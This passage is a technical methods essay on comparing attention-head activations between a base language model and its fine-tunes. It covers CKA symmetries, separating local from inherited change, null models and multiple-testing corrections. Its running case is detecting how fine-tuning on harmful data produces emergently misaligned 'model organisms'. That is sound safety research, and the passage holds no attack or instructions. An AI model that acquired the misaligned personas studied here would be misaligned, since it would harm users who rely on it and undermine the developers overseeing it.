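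$$z_t = \sum_i p_{ti}\, W_V x_i, \qquad a_t = W_O z_t$$

Take any invertible matrix $G$ with $d_{\text{head}}$ rows and columns. Multiply the values by it, and undo the change in the output projection:

$$W_V' = G W_V, \qquad W_O' = W_O G^{-1}$$

The attention weights do not involve $W_V$, so they stay the same. The raw output becomes $z_t' = G z_t$, and the projected output is

$$a_t' = W_O G^{-1} G z_t = a_t$$

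The model therefore produces the same output on every input. With the raw outputs stacked as rows of $Z$, however, their Gram matrix changes from $ZZ^\top$ to

$$Z'Z'^\top = Z\, G^\top G\, Z^\top$$

CKA on the raw outputs stays at 1 if $G$ is a rotation or reflection, even if uniformly rescaled. Any other $G$ lowers the score, provided the centred raw outputs vary in all $d_{\text{head}}$ directions.

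Doubling one of two equally strong coordinates gives a score of 0.86, as in the earlier example, but this time the two models behave identically. The score can be even lower for larger heads. If 128 directions carry equal variance and $G$ stretches one of them enormously, the score falls to $1/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.09.

*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this symmetry as a lemma and concludes that the attention output determines only the product of the two matrices. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, states it separately for each head of a layer. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which restrict the corresponding symmetry between queries and keys, but the value-output symmetry doesn't depend on how a model encodes positions (*Same Function, Different Gradients*, 2026). The equality is exact only in exact arithmetic,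 because rounding the transformed weights back to their stored precision can change the results slightly (*Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, 2026).

Many models also share one value matrix among several heads. According to *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, the same $G$ must then apply to the whole group, and each head's block of $W_O$ must undo it. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has only two sets of value weights per layer, each shared by eight heads, so changing one set changes the raw outputs of all eight. Heads 1 and 4 of layer 21, two of the three that recurred in Haseeb and Tahir's patching rankings, share a set.

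The Gram matrix of the projected outputs is $Z\,W_O^\top W_O\,Z^\top$, which doesn't change under any $G$. $W_O^\top W_O$ weights each direction of $z$ by how strongly the head writes it to the residual stream, so a change in a direction that $W_O$ maps almost to zero has little effect on the score.

A projected output has as many entries as the stream, 2,048 in this model, but it is a linear function of 128 numbers, so it varies in at most 128 directions and its effective dimension can't exceed 128. On 150 prompts, unrelated projected outputs therefore score at most about 0.46 with the standard formula, the value for a 128-dimensional head, compared with 0.93 for a full layer.

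Haseeb and Tahir use $z$ for a head's raw output, as here, while Adler and colleagues use it for the output after $W_O$ is applied.

### When the coordinates matter for LoRA fine-tunes

A fine-tune starts with its base's $W_V$ and $W_O$, so the coordinates inside each head match the base's at first. Training can change these coordinates without changing the model's function only if its changes to the two matrices cancel out.

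If a LoRA leaves $W_O$ frozen, any change in $z$ also changes $a$, because the 128 columns of a head's $W_O$ block are normally linearly independent. The raw and projected scores may still differ because they weight directions differently.

Haseeb and Tahir's organisms have LoRA updates on both matrices, so a harmless change of coordinates is possible. Stretching one coordinate takes a rank-1 update to each matrix. Changing all 128 would take rank 128, which is more than their rank-32 updates allow. Training puts little pressure on the weights to change in either way, since the loss stays the same along such a change and its gradient has no component in that direction. The weights may still drift, because AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's update separately, can behave differently in two coordinate systems that describe the same function. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto,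 Watanabe and Kera, 2026) therefore restricts its analysis to reorderings and sign flips of a head's coordinates, under which AdamW behaves the same way.

Their study gives some evidence about shared coordinates. They trained LoRA updates on the query and value matrices of seven CLIP models, which relate images to text. Separately pretrained models should have unrelated head coordinates. If those coordinates are fully random, the cosine between two models' updates for the same task should typically be at most about 0.0074, under simplifying assumptions about how the update is spread over heads. Two runs on the same pretrained model share its coordinates. The cosine between updates was enough to identify reliably which model a LoRA came from. This fits the view that fine-tunes of one base stay in its coordinates, but they froze $W_O$, so the experiments do not test whether the coordinates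 drift when training also updates it.

Raw outputs are probably safe to compare for a lightly trained organism, but they are unsafe for models trained from different seeds and doubtful after long full fine-tuning. The projected output is the better default in all these cases. Computing both takes little compute and helps show what changed. If the raw score is low but the projected score is near 1, this suggests a change of coordinates, or changes in directions that $W_O$ barely writes. A raw score near 1 with a low projected score means that $W_O$ has changed.

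### Changed weights or changed inputs?

A head's output, like a whole layer's activations, can change even if fine-tuning leaves the head's own weights unchanged, because changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. The head may then attend to different tokens and output a different vector. This part of the change is called inherited, and the part caused by changes to the head's own weights is called local.

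To separate them, a researcher can run each model's head on the other model's inputs. Let $f_B$ and $f_M$ be the same head with the base's and the fine-tune's weights, and let $x_B$ and $x_M$ be the streams that enter its layer in the two models. Two of the four combinations come from the ordinary runs, and the other two need an extra computation. For a toy head that multiplies a single number by 2 in the base and by 3 in the fine-tune, with an input of 1.0 in the base and 1.5 in the fine-tune, the outputs are:

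| | Base's input | Fine-tune's input |
|---|---|---|
| Base's head | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned head | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The output rose by 2.5 in total. New weights on the old input account for 1.0, and the old weights on the new input account for another 1.0. The remaining 0.5 appears only when both change. In general,

$$f_M(x_M) - f_B(x_B) = \underbrace{f_M(x_B) - f_B(x_B)}_{\text{local}} + \underbrace{f_B(x_M) - f_B(x_B)}_{\text{inherited}} + \text{interaction}$$

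The check is run both ways because changes to a head's weights and changes to its inputs can interact. Suppose training gave a head new query weights that respond to a direction which only the fine-tune's earlier layers write. The base's inputs lack that direction, so on them the fine-tuned head behaves like the base's head. The base's head doesn't respond to the direction even when the fine-tune's inputs contain it. Each check alone would suggest that nothing happened, although the two changes together alter the output.

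The researcher saves the stream entering each layer for every token up to the last one of interest, because each head also attends to earlier tokens. They then feed the base's saved stream through the fine-tune's normalisation and attention at that layer, and the fine-tune's saved stream through the base's. One run covers all 16 heads of a layer. Feeding each model its own saved stream should reproduce the original outputs exactly, which is a useful test of the code.

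CKA can then compare each of the three other outputs with the base's head on the base's inputs. A score near 1 for $f_M(x_B)$ and a low score for $f_B(x_M)$ suggest an inherited change, and the opposite pattern suggests a local one. The scores don't add up the way displacements do, so the shares should come from the displacements. (In the toy example CKA would miss the change altogether, because it ignores overall scale.)

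Two cases need no check. LoRA on the attention and MLP matrices does not change the token embeddings, so every first-layer head gets the same input in both models and its change is entirely local. If training froze a head's weights and its layer's normalisation, the head's change is entirely inherited.

The distinction between inherited and local changes also affects patching. Haseeb and Tahir copied each head's output from the organism's own run into the base, so the copied vector included both. A head in layer 21 could rank highly because it passes on a change made in an earlier layer. Copying $f_M(x_B)$ instead would show how much the head's own new weights contribute, apart from any interaction.

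### Comparing attention patterns instead

Some studies compare a head's attention patterns but not its outputs. Each column of an attention pattern corresponds to the same token in both models, so the patterns can be compared using cosine similarity or a divergence between probability distributions, without first aligning the models' coordinates.

A head's attention pattern and its output can change separately. If training alters the value weights, a head can attend to the same tokens as before and write something different. In long texts, the pattern can also change while the output stays the same. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) distinguishes the part of an attention pattern that contributes to the output from the part that has no effect on it. For example, if a head can attend to 200 tokens and has 128 dimensions, its attention weights can shift in at least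 71 independent directions without changing its output.

Fine-tuning a model as a classifier has changed both its representations and its attention patterns most in the top layers. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) found this by comparing BERT and XLNet with their fine-tuned versions, using CKA for the representations and a divergence for the attention patterns. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* found that attention changed most in the last two layers of its model, whether or not the comparison included the part of the attention pattern that cancels out in the head's output.

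Adler and colleagues' results from pretraining are less reassuring. They used linear CKA to measure how each head's attention changed across 19 checkpoints in each of three Pythia language models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. For each head, they built a table covering the 1,000 most frequent token types. Each entry is the average attention that a token of one type gives to a token of another when both occur, computed over about 2 million tokens of web text. They used these tables because attention patterns from different texts have different lengths and can't directly form the rows of one matrix.

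They centred the columns of each table and approximated it with a rank-96 matrix to save computation, which changed the score by less than 0.001. They then computed CKA for each head and averaged the scores over heads. They also left out pairs of types that occurred together fewer than 20 times, because a few badly estimated entries otherwise dominated the score.

For roughly the first 32 to 64 training steps, neighbouring checkpoints scored between 0.99 and 1.00. But over about the first hundred steps, the loss fell by more than three nats, which means the typical probability of the correct next token rose about twentyfold. Adler and colleagues conclude that the early learning happened in the values, the MLPs and the embeddings. The attention patterns then reorganised quickly. The lowest score between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.71 in the smallest model, 0.67 in the middle one and 0.40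 in the largest. By step 16,000, the score had recovered to about 0.9 in the two smaller models and 0.75 in the largest.

Fine-tuning changes a model much less than the start of pretraining does, but a high similarity between a head's attention patterns before and after fine-tuning still does not show that its output stayed the same. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks both attention and representations for this reason. It reports that drift in representations, measured with CKA, predicts how much performance the model loses on other tasks, while drift in attention characterises the adaptation itself.

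### One score for all the heads

A quicker alternative to 576 scores is to leave the heads of each layer side by side and compute one score per layer. The Gram matrix of the combined raw outputs is the sum of the heads' Gram matrices, so heads with more variance count more, and CKA squares the difference. Suppose a layer has 16 heads that vary independently of one another, and fine-tuning replaces the output of some of them with something unrelated of the same variance. With unlimited inputs, the combined scores are:

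| What fine-tuning replaced | Combined score |
|---|---|
| One of 16 equally strong heads | 0.94 |
| One head with a quarter of the others' variance | 0.996 |
| Every head except one with ten times the others' variance | 0.87 |

Each replaced head would score 0 if compared on its own. In the last row, 15 of the 16 heads have changed completely, but the layer still looks fairly similar to the base.

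Combining raw outputs also makes the score depend on the scale of each head's values, which doesn't affect the separate scores. *Same Function, Different Gradients* describes the simplest change of value coordinates, which multiplies one head's $W_V$ by a constant and divides its $W_O$ by the same constant. The model still computes the same function, and each head's own CKA stays at 1. But if the constant is 10 and the heads were equally strong, the combined score falls to 0.29.

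The output of the whole attention module avoids this because it is the sum of the heads' projected outputs. Changes in two heads can cancel in that sum. Later layers receive only the sum, so changes that cancel don't affect them, but a researcher looking for changed heads would miss both.

Averaging separate scores can also hide changes. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* measures how widely attention is spread and averages the result over images, heads and 12 blocks. It reports the last block separately because a rise in one block can offset a fall in another. Adler and colleagues computed CKA for each head but plotted the average over heads, although their measurements show that some heads became highly selective while others stayed close to their initial, near-uniform attention.

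A single score per module is the right choice when heads in one model don't correspond to particular heads in the other. As *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains, reordering the heads of a layer only reorders the terms of a sum, so head 1 of one training run needn't correspond to head 1 of another. Between a base model and its fine-tune, the numbering does carry over. Swapping two heads of width 128 would generally take an update of rank 128, which a rank-32 LoRA can't make.

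Schulz and colleagues compared models from 30 random starts, so they scored whole attention modules. They used every token of the evaluation set as a row and applied the standard formula without debiasing. The bias is small for models this tiny once there are a thousand or so independent rows, since the main two-layer design has two heads and a width of 20, and the four-layer design has four heads and a width of 8. The attention outputs became more similar in the four-layer models too, where starting with ten epochs on one part of the grammar raised the average score from 0.249 to 0.323. (The paper's table gives this as a rise of 8.3%, but the scores imply 30%.) These scores show that the attention modules became more alike across seeds, but not whether the change was in one head or all of them.

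Comparing attention and MLP layers separately is informative even without isolating single heads. *Objectives Matter* (2023) compared two vision transformers trained on images in different ways. Fine-tuning markedly increased the similarity between their attention layers. For the first layer of each MLP, it increased similarity early in the network and reduced it deeper in the network.

### What researchers have published so far

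Nobody seems to have published a comparison that computes CKA separately for every head's output between a language model and its fine-tune. Studies that apply CKA to fine-tunes mostly compare whole layers, as Ciaperoni and colleagues did. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) likewise computes it from the hidden states at every layer of four models. It takes a score of 1 to mean that fine-tuning left the representation unchanged. That interpretation is too strong, because rotating the representations or shifting them all by the same vector also gives 1.

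Work on individual heads has used other measures. *DeformAr* (2025), a study of models that find names in text, computes two cosine similarities between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of each head, one for its attention scores and one for its query, key and value weights. The weight cosine depends on the coordinates inside the head, which is acceptable here because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) includes linear CKA as a baseline, but it compares the weights of heads within one model.

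*Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (2024) collected the data closest to what this comparison needs. It recorded the raw output of every head, a vector of 64 numbers, at every token before and after fine-tuning. It then trained classifiers to predict the model's response from these outputs. This tests whether a head's output contains information about the response, not how much the output changed.

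There is therefore no published range of per-head scores for ordinary, harmless fine-tunes. A researcher who finds a score of 0.9 at head 4 of layer 21 can't look up whether that is low. Among 576 heads, some will also have unusually low scores by chance.

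## Which null answers which question?

Scores from a range of harmless fine-tunes would form a null distribution, but collecting them takes many training runs. Shuffling one model's inputs and recomputing the score also gives a null and takes much less compute, but it only tests whether the two models are related at all. A fine-tune and its base are related by construction, so a score above the shuffled null provides no information about what fine-tuning did.

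Suppose a researcher runs 150 separately written prompts through a base model and two of its fine-tunes. One fine-tune has a debiased CKA of 0.98 with the base, and the other has 0.60. Most shuffled scores fall within about 0.02 of zero, so both fine-tunes score higher than every shuffle and get the same p-value. The researcher usually wants to know whether 0.60 is lower than ordinary fine-tuning would produce, which shuffling cannot show.

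*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical practice, makes the general point that different nulls answer different questions. It lists several that are cheap to build, including networks with randomised weights, partially trained checkpoints and random rotations of a representation. Random rotations are useless for testing a CKA score, because CKA ignores rotations and every draw would return the observed value. For a base and its fine-tune, six nulls are worth considering:

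| Null | How to make it | What stays the same | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Permute the rows of one activation matrix | Each model's activations, including their effective dimension | The two models are related |
| Identical copy | Compare the base with a second copy of itself | Everything except numerical noise and any randomness in the method | Fine-tuning changed something here |
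| Same recipe, other seed | Repeat the fine-tune with new random numbers | Base, data and all settings | Two fine-tunes differ by more than run-to-run variation |
| Benign fine-tune | Train the base on harmless data | Base, data size, format, steps, learning rate, adapter rank | The harmful data changed the model more than harmless data does |
| Random weight change | Add random numbers to each weight matrix that training changed | Base, and the size of the change in each matrix | Training did something that an arbitrary change of this size does not |
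| Random heads | Draw other heads from the same layers | Both models, and the number of heads per layer | These heads stand out from their neighbours |

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Shuffling is the right null when two models might really be unrelated, for example a vision model and a language model. Gröger and colleagues built a calibration procedure on it that works with any similarity score $s$. They draw $K$ random permutations, apply each to the rows of $Y$, and compute a null score $s^{(k)}$ each time. The p-value is

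$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1}$$

The added ones count the observed pairing as one of the possible orderings, so $p$ can never be zero. If the models are unrelated and every ordering of the rows is equally likely, the chance of getting $p \le 0.05$ is at most 5%, however few permutations the researcher draws. The number of permutations only limits how small $p$ can get. With 200 permutations, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/201, or about 0.005.

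The procedure also sets a threshold. It sorts the $K$ null scores together with the observed one and takes the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ as $\tau_\alpha$. With 200 permutations and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 191st of 201 scores. The calibrated score is zero below the threshold and keeps its maximum at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau_\alpha}{1 - \tau_\alpha},\; 0\right)$$

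For standard CKA, this rescaling nearly undoes the upward bias. As shown earlier, a pair with true score $\rho$ and noise baseline $b$ scores about $\rho + (1-\rho)b$. Subtracting $b$ and dividing by $1-b$ would recover $\rho$, and the rescaling does almost the same thing because its threshold is only slightly above $b$. It would bring the head and the layer that scored 0.89 and 0.99 on 150 prompts back to about 0.80, the true score of both. Gröger and colleagues also found that their calibration closely matches the analytical corrections for CKA.

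The average of the shuffled scores doesn't even require shuffling. Over all permutations, standard linear CKA averages exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat\gamma_X\,\hat\gamma_Y}}{n-1}$$

where $\hat\gamma_X$ and $\hat\gamma_Y$ are the effective dimensions computed from the two centred activation matrices themselves. For 2,048 isotropic dimensions on 150 prompts, both are about 139, and the average is 0.93. The threshold still requires shuffling, because it depends on how widely the scores spread.

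#### Reporting the best match

Studies that compare unrelated models often compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. The highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one, so deeper models look more alike simply because they have more layers to search. Gröger and colleagues therefore calibrate the maximum. For each permutation, they apply the same row reordering to every layer of one model, recompute the whole table of scores and keep its highest entry. They then compare the observed maximum with these null maxima using the same formulas.

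Using one permutation for all layers matters because neighbouring layers are similar, so a shuffle that lines up similar inputs raises the score at many layers. If each layer had its own permutation, their scores would vary independently, the null maxima would be too high and the test would miss real similarity. In simulations with random layers, the uncalibrated maximum was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still left some inflation, while calibrating the maximum removed it.

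Their main application was the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that as models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. They used 1,024 image-text pairs, language models from three families and vision models from five, which gave 204 vision-language model pairs. For each model pair, they took the best score over all pairs of layers, then correlated these scores with the language model's capability.

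| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry. They report that CKA does not systematically increase with model size after calibration, which slightly overstates the result, because a correlation of 0.45 is consistent with a modest trend.

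#### An unbiased estimate instead of an empirical zero

Xiong and colleagues accept that this kind of calibration has corrected overconfident claims of similarity, but they object that an empirical zero point doesn't address the bias from sampling only some inputs and neurons. They argue that an unbiased estimator, such as theirs for the squared centred kernel distance, avoids this bias.

The objection is strong for brain recordings. Recording too few neurons can make a score too low, and shuffling can't reveal this because shuffled debiased scores are near zero however many neurons are recorded. The objection is weaker for language models, where no dimensions are missing.

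An unbiased estimate of a distance also doesn't replace a null, because it doesn't show whether chance could produce a distance of that size. Xiong and colleagues say that testing for a distance of zero still requires a permutation test or a similar resampling method. Their null hypothesis is that the two models arrange the inputs identically, which is the opposite of Gröger's shuffled null, where the models are unrelated.

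### Shuffling inputs that come in groups

The guarantee on the p-value fails when the rows are not interchangeable, as with tokens from the same document. In the earlier extreme case, 10,000 tokens come from 100 documents, all tokens in a document have the same activation, and the 2,048 dimensions are isotropic. Two unrelated models then score about 0.95. Shuffling all 10,000 rows freely scatters each document's tokens, and by the formula above the shuffled scores average about 0.01. The test would therefore give strong but false evidence that the models are related.

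Gröger and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method and call for restricted permutations, which keep the groups intact. Here that means shuffling whole documents, so all the tokens of document 7 in one model might be paired, in their original order, with all the tokens of document 43 in the other. In the extreme case, the shuffled scores then average 0.95, as they should. Documents of different lengths first have to be cut to the same length. For Haseeb and Tahir's texts, the eight answers to a prompt would move together.

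Only the number of groups determines how small the p-value can meaningfully get. Five documents have 120 orderings, so the p-value can't meaningfully fall below 1/120, even if each document has thousands of tokens.

Shuffling prompts only within each topic makes the null harder to beat. If a third of the prompts are medical, a third financial and a third about sports, two models can beat a free shuffle just because both separate the topics. Shuffling within topics keeps that shared separation in the null scores, so a pair of models that beats this null has representations that are similar in more than how they separate topics.

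### An identical copy, and a second seed

Comparing the base with an identical copy tests whether a method reports differences where none exist. For linear CKA, this mainly checks the code, since the score should be 1. Running the copy with a different batch size is still useful because it can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting differences show how much numerical noise to expect.

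Comparing two identical copies of a model is a more demanding test for methods that must learn from the data. Kassem and colleagues ran this test on their crosscoder method, Delta-Crosscoder, using two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each feature in the shared dictionary, the method computes a relative norm, which is the length of the feature's vector in one model divided by the sum of its lengths in both. A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 0 or 1 means only one does. The relative norms of the features set aside for differences ranged only from 0.492 to 0.506, and none of these features passed the checks the researchers used to validate features in real model organisms.

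This is good evidence that the method doesn't report differences that don't exist, but it doesn't show that a feature found in a misaligned model organism comes from the misalignment. A sensitive method should find features in a harmless fine-tune too.

Repeating the same fine-tune with another seed changes only the random numbers, such as the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the training examples. This shows how much a result varies between training runs. Suppose a medical and a financial organism have a CKA of 0.93 with each other at some layer. If repeated runs of the medical recipe score between 0.96 and 0.98 with one another, the two organisms differ by more than run-to-run variation. If the repeated runs score between 0.90 and 0.98, that variation may be enough to explain the difference. Resampling the prompts can't measure this variation, because every resample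 uses the same trained models.

Reruns of the same fine-tune can produce similar representations. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* compared two random restarts of an ALBERT fine-tune and found that their later-layer representations at the classification token were similar. It suggests this is because both restarts began from the same pretrained weights.

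Stability across seeds can also mean only that each run has the same pattern of similarity between its own layers. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained a model from three seeds for 10 billion tokens each and computed CKA between the layers within each run. The resulting tables correlated above 0.99 across seeds. Runs can share this pattern and still arrange the inputs differently from one another.

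Since every rerun uses the same harmful data, this null can't separate the effect of the harm from the effect of training.

### Benign fine-tunes

A researcher needs fine-tunes on harmless data to show that harmful data changed a model more than harmless data would have. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) has a good design for this. It fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. It also trained controls for 12 of the datasets, using the same prompts, settings and seed but with aligned answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself explains the harmful behaviour.

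These controls tested behaviour, but the same design works for CKA. A researcher compares each control with the base at the site of interest and checks whether the organism's score is unusually low. The p-value now counts the controls that score *at or below* the organism:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : s_r \le s_{\text{organism}}\}}{R+1}$$

A single control can't give a p-value below 1/2. The 12 controls for one base would allow 1/13, or 0.077, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Nineteen seeds of one harmless dataset support a claim about that dataset, while 19 different harmless datasets support a broader claim about harmless fine-tuning. In the second case, the ranking is fair only if the harmless datasets all resemble the harmful one about equally closely.

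Pairing each organism with its own control gives a stronger test with the same models. If the harmful answers made no difference, each organism would be equally likely to score above or below its control. There would then be a 1 in 4,096 chance of all 12 organisms scoring below their controls, provided the datasets are independent. This tests a claim about harmful answers across datasets, not about any one organism.

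The control also has to be trained by the same method as the organism. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. Low-rank LoRA produced broad misalignment and moved the model's representations towards a misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning didn't, and moved them the other way. Comparing a LoRA organism with a fully fine-tuned control would therefore show a difference that the data didn't cause.

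A prompt-matched control can still differ from the organism in how much the base had to learn. The base already tends to give aligned answers, so training on more of them may change it little. Harmful answers are less probable under the base and give it more to learn. A low similarity score for the organism could therefore reflect how improbable the answers were rather than their harmfulness. A second type of control could separate these explanations by training on harmless answers that are about as improbable under the base as the harmful ones, such as advice in rhyming verse.

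### Random weight changes

A random weight change needs no training. For each weight matrix that fine-tuning changed, the researcher draws a random update of the same rank, scales it to the trained update's Frobenius norm and adds it to the base matrix. If the randomly changed model scores as low as the organism, the low score reflects the amount of weight change rather than what the model learned.

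The opposite result is less informative, because a trained update can move activations much further than a random one of the same norm. A rank-1 update, for example, responds to a single input direction. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction has a squared cosine of 1/2,048 on average with any given activation. If the trained direction has a cosine of 0.5 with typical activations, the squared cosine is 1/4, and the trained update moves the output about 23 times as far. Nearly any trained update would then exceed the random null.

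*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) found that the size of a weight change can be a poor guide to its effect on predictions, even among trained changes. When randomly placed subsets of LoRA parameters were trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, the effective weight change was similar in size to that of LoRA and of carefully chosen subsets, but the model's predictions stayed almost the same as the base's.

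The conclusion can also depend on how size is defined. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) compared LoRA-Norm, a method that rescales a LoRA update after training, with simpler rescalings of equal strength as controls. When the control matched the Frobenius norm of each module, LoRA-Norm was 1.44 percentage points better on the target task, averaged over 18 checkpoints. But the control's median "functional energy", a measure of how strongly an update acts, was 2.88 times that of LoRA-Norm. When the control matched functional energy instead, the average gap shrank to 0.15 points.

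For a CKA comparison, the most important measure of an update's size is how far it moves the activations. A researcher can therefore scale the random update until it moves the activations as far as the trained update does, and report the result alongside the one from the norm-matched random update.

Both versions assume that the comparison is with the checkpoint where the fine-tune started. If the comparison is with an earlier model, such as the raw pretrained one, the weights also include an earlier change $\Gamma$. Adding an update $Z$ gives a total squared distance of

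$$\|\Gamma + Z\|_F^2 = \|\Gamma\|_F^2 + \|Z\|_F^2 + 2\langle \Gamma, Z\rangle_F$$

*Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a weighted form of this identity to point out that matching the norm of one component doesn't determine the total distance. If $\Gamma$ and $Z$ both have norm 1, the total distance is 2 when they point the same way and about 1.4 when they are at right angles. A random update will nearly always be close to perpendicular to the other component, but a trained one may not be.

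### Random heads from the same layers

Studies of attention heads often select a few heads and show that intervening on them changes the output. Intervening on other heads in the same layers might also change it. The null is a random set of the unselected heads, with as many from each layer as in the selected set.

A single random set is not enough for a baseline. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested 12 ways of finding the 100 heads of a vision-language model that attend most to relevant parts of an image. They steered each set's attention towards the correct picture or a wrong one, and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. Single random sets of heads from the same layers had effects from −0.34 to +0.84. Two earlier studies had each used one random set as their baseline, so their comparisons depended heavily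 on which set they drew.

None of the 12 discovered sets of heads steered significantly better than its 20 random control sets. But when the heads were blocked from attending to the image at all, two of the 12 sets had effects 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. These effects remained when the random heads also matched the selected ones in how much they attended to the image.

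*ObserverBench* (2026) matches each selected head more closely, using a control from the same layer and key-value group with similar attention specificity and output norm. Matching within a group makes sense because its heads share value weights. The benchmark doesn't match on the intervention's effect; doing so would remove the difference under test. It also selects heads on one set of prompts and tests them on another, as does *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026). Without this split, the selected heads would have an advantage because they were chosen on the test prompts.

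When an experiment selects more than half of a layer's heads, too few remain to form a separate control set of the same size. In one experiment, *Thought Anchors* (2025) disabled 512 heads, including most of those in some late layers. For those layers, the control used the heads that scored lowest on the selection criterion. If the experiment had selected 60% of a layer's heads, the control also took 60%, so the two sets shared 20% of the layer's heads. This overlap makes the two conditions more alike, which weakens the test.

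For a base and its fine-tune, this null could test whether the three heads with the lowest CKA matter more for the new behaviour than three other heads from the same layers. It can't show that harmful training caused their low CKA, because the control heads come from the same fine-tuned model.

### Scanning hundreds of heads

A researcher who tests every head of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gets 576 p-values. Even if no head changed more than it does in benign fine-tunes, about 29 of these p-values would be 0.05 or below. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that some activation components of a BERT model with random weights correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at $p < 0.05$. The title refers to a similar result from a 2009 study, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. Without a correction for multiple tests, standard analysis identified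 parts of its brain as responding to the emotions in the pictures.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false discovery. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. The correction affects how many null draws a study needs:

- Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, which becomes 0.57 after correction. They therefore drew 250 random sets for the two best candidates, whose corrected value was 0.048.
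- *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared the effect of removing a direction from the activations with the effect of removing 500 random ones. The smallest possible p-value is 0.002, or 0.016 after correcting for eight tests.
- For 576 heads, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00009, which takes 11,519 null draws.

Running 11,519 shuffles takes little compute, but training that many benign fine-tunes is impractical. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Gröger and colleagues applied across their model pairs, is a less strict alternative. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the heads reported, but it also has little power with very few null draws unless many heads are significant.

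The maximum-statistic idea gets around this. Since a changed head has a low score, the scan uses minima:

1. Train $R$ benign fine-tunes. Compute debiased CKA with the base at every head, for the controls and for the organism.
2. At each head, subtract the mean over all $R+1$ models and divide by their standard deviation. Otherwise the heads that vary most between fine-tunes would dominate.
3. For each control, keep only the lowest standardised score among its 576 heads.
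4. For each head of the organism, count the controls whose lowest score is at or below that head's score. Add one and divide by $R+1$.

With 19 controls, a head can reach $p = 0.05$ for the whole scan. The method also accounts for heads that change together, because each minimum comes from a single trained model. However, a head passes only if it stands out more than the most extreme head of every control, so the test would miss moderate changes spread over many heads.

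### What cannot be matched at once

A matched null must, by definition, match both the training recipe and the amount of change, but researchers can rarely do both. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) shows how matching one property can unmatch another. Xia fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on satellite images and on pictures of pets, using full fine-tuning and rank-8 LoRA. Each method used the same four learning rates and five seeds, for a total of 80 runs.

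At matched learning rates, LoRA kept far more of CLIP's ability to classify images from other datasets than full fine-tuning did. Averaged over all the pet runs, accuracy on those datasets was 58.0% for LoRA and 8.5% for full fine-tuning, compared with 60.2% for the original model. But at the lowest learning rate, LoRA reached only 19.1% accuracy on the pets, so those runs preserved the original model partly because they had hardly learned the new task.

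A fairer comparison uses runs that learned the task equally well. LoRA at the highest learning rate reached 91.9% on the pets, and full fine-tuning at its best rate reached 91.2%. On the other images, LoRA scored 51.9% and full fine-tuning 5.0%. LoRA's advantage in this study is therefore real, though a little smaller than it appeared in the average over learning rates.

In a supplementary analysis of the satellite images, Xia also found that mean CKA with the original encoder was 0.82 for LoRA and 0.69 for full fine-tuning. The same caution applies to this gap. The same learning rate isn't equivalent in the two methods, because in LoRA it scales the updates to $A$ and $B$ rather than to the weights themselves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, found that LoRA changed the weights only about a seventh as much as full fine-tuning.

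The same problem arises between a harmful and a benign fine-tune that use the same method. Here are some invented numbers for one layer:

| Model | Training steps | Typical displacement | CKA with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| Benign | 400 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| Benign, trained for longer | 900 | 3.0 | 0.90 |

The harmful data changed the layer more than benign data did over the same number of training steps. But benign training that moves the activations as far lowers CKA by the same amount, so the harmful model is not unusual for its displacement. The right control depends on which of these two claims the researcher wants to make.

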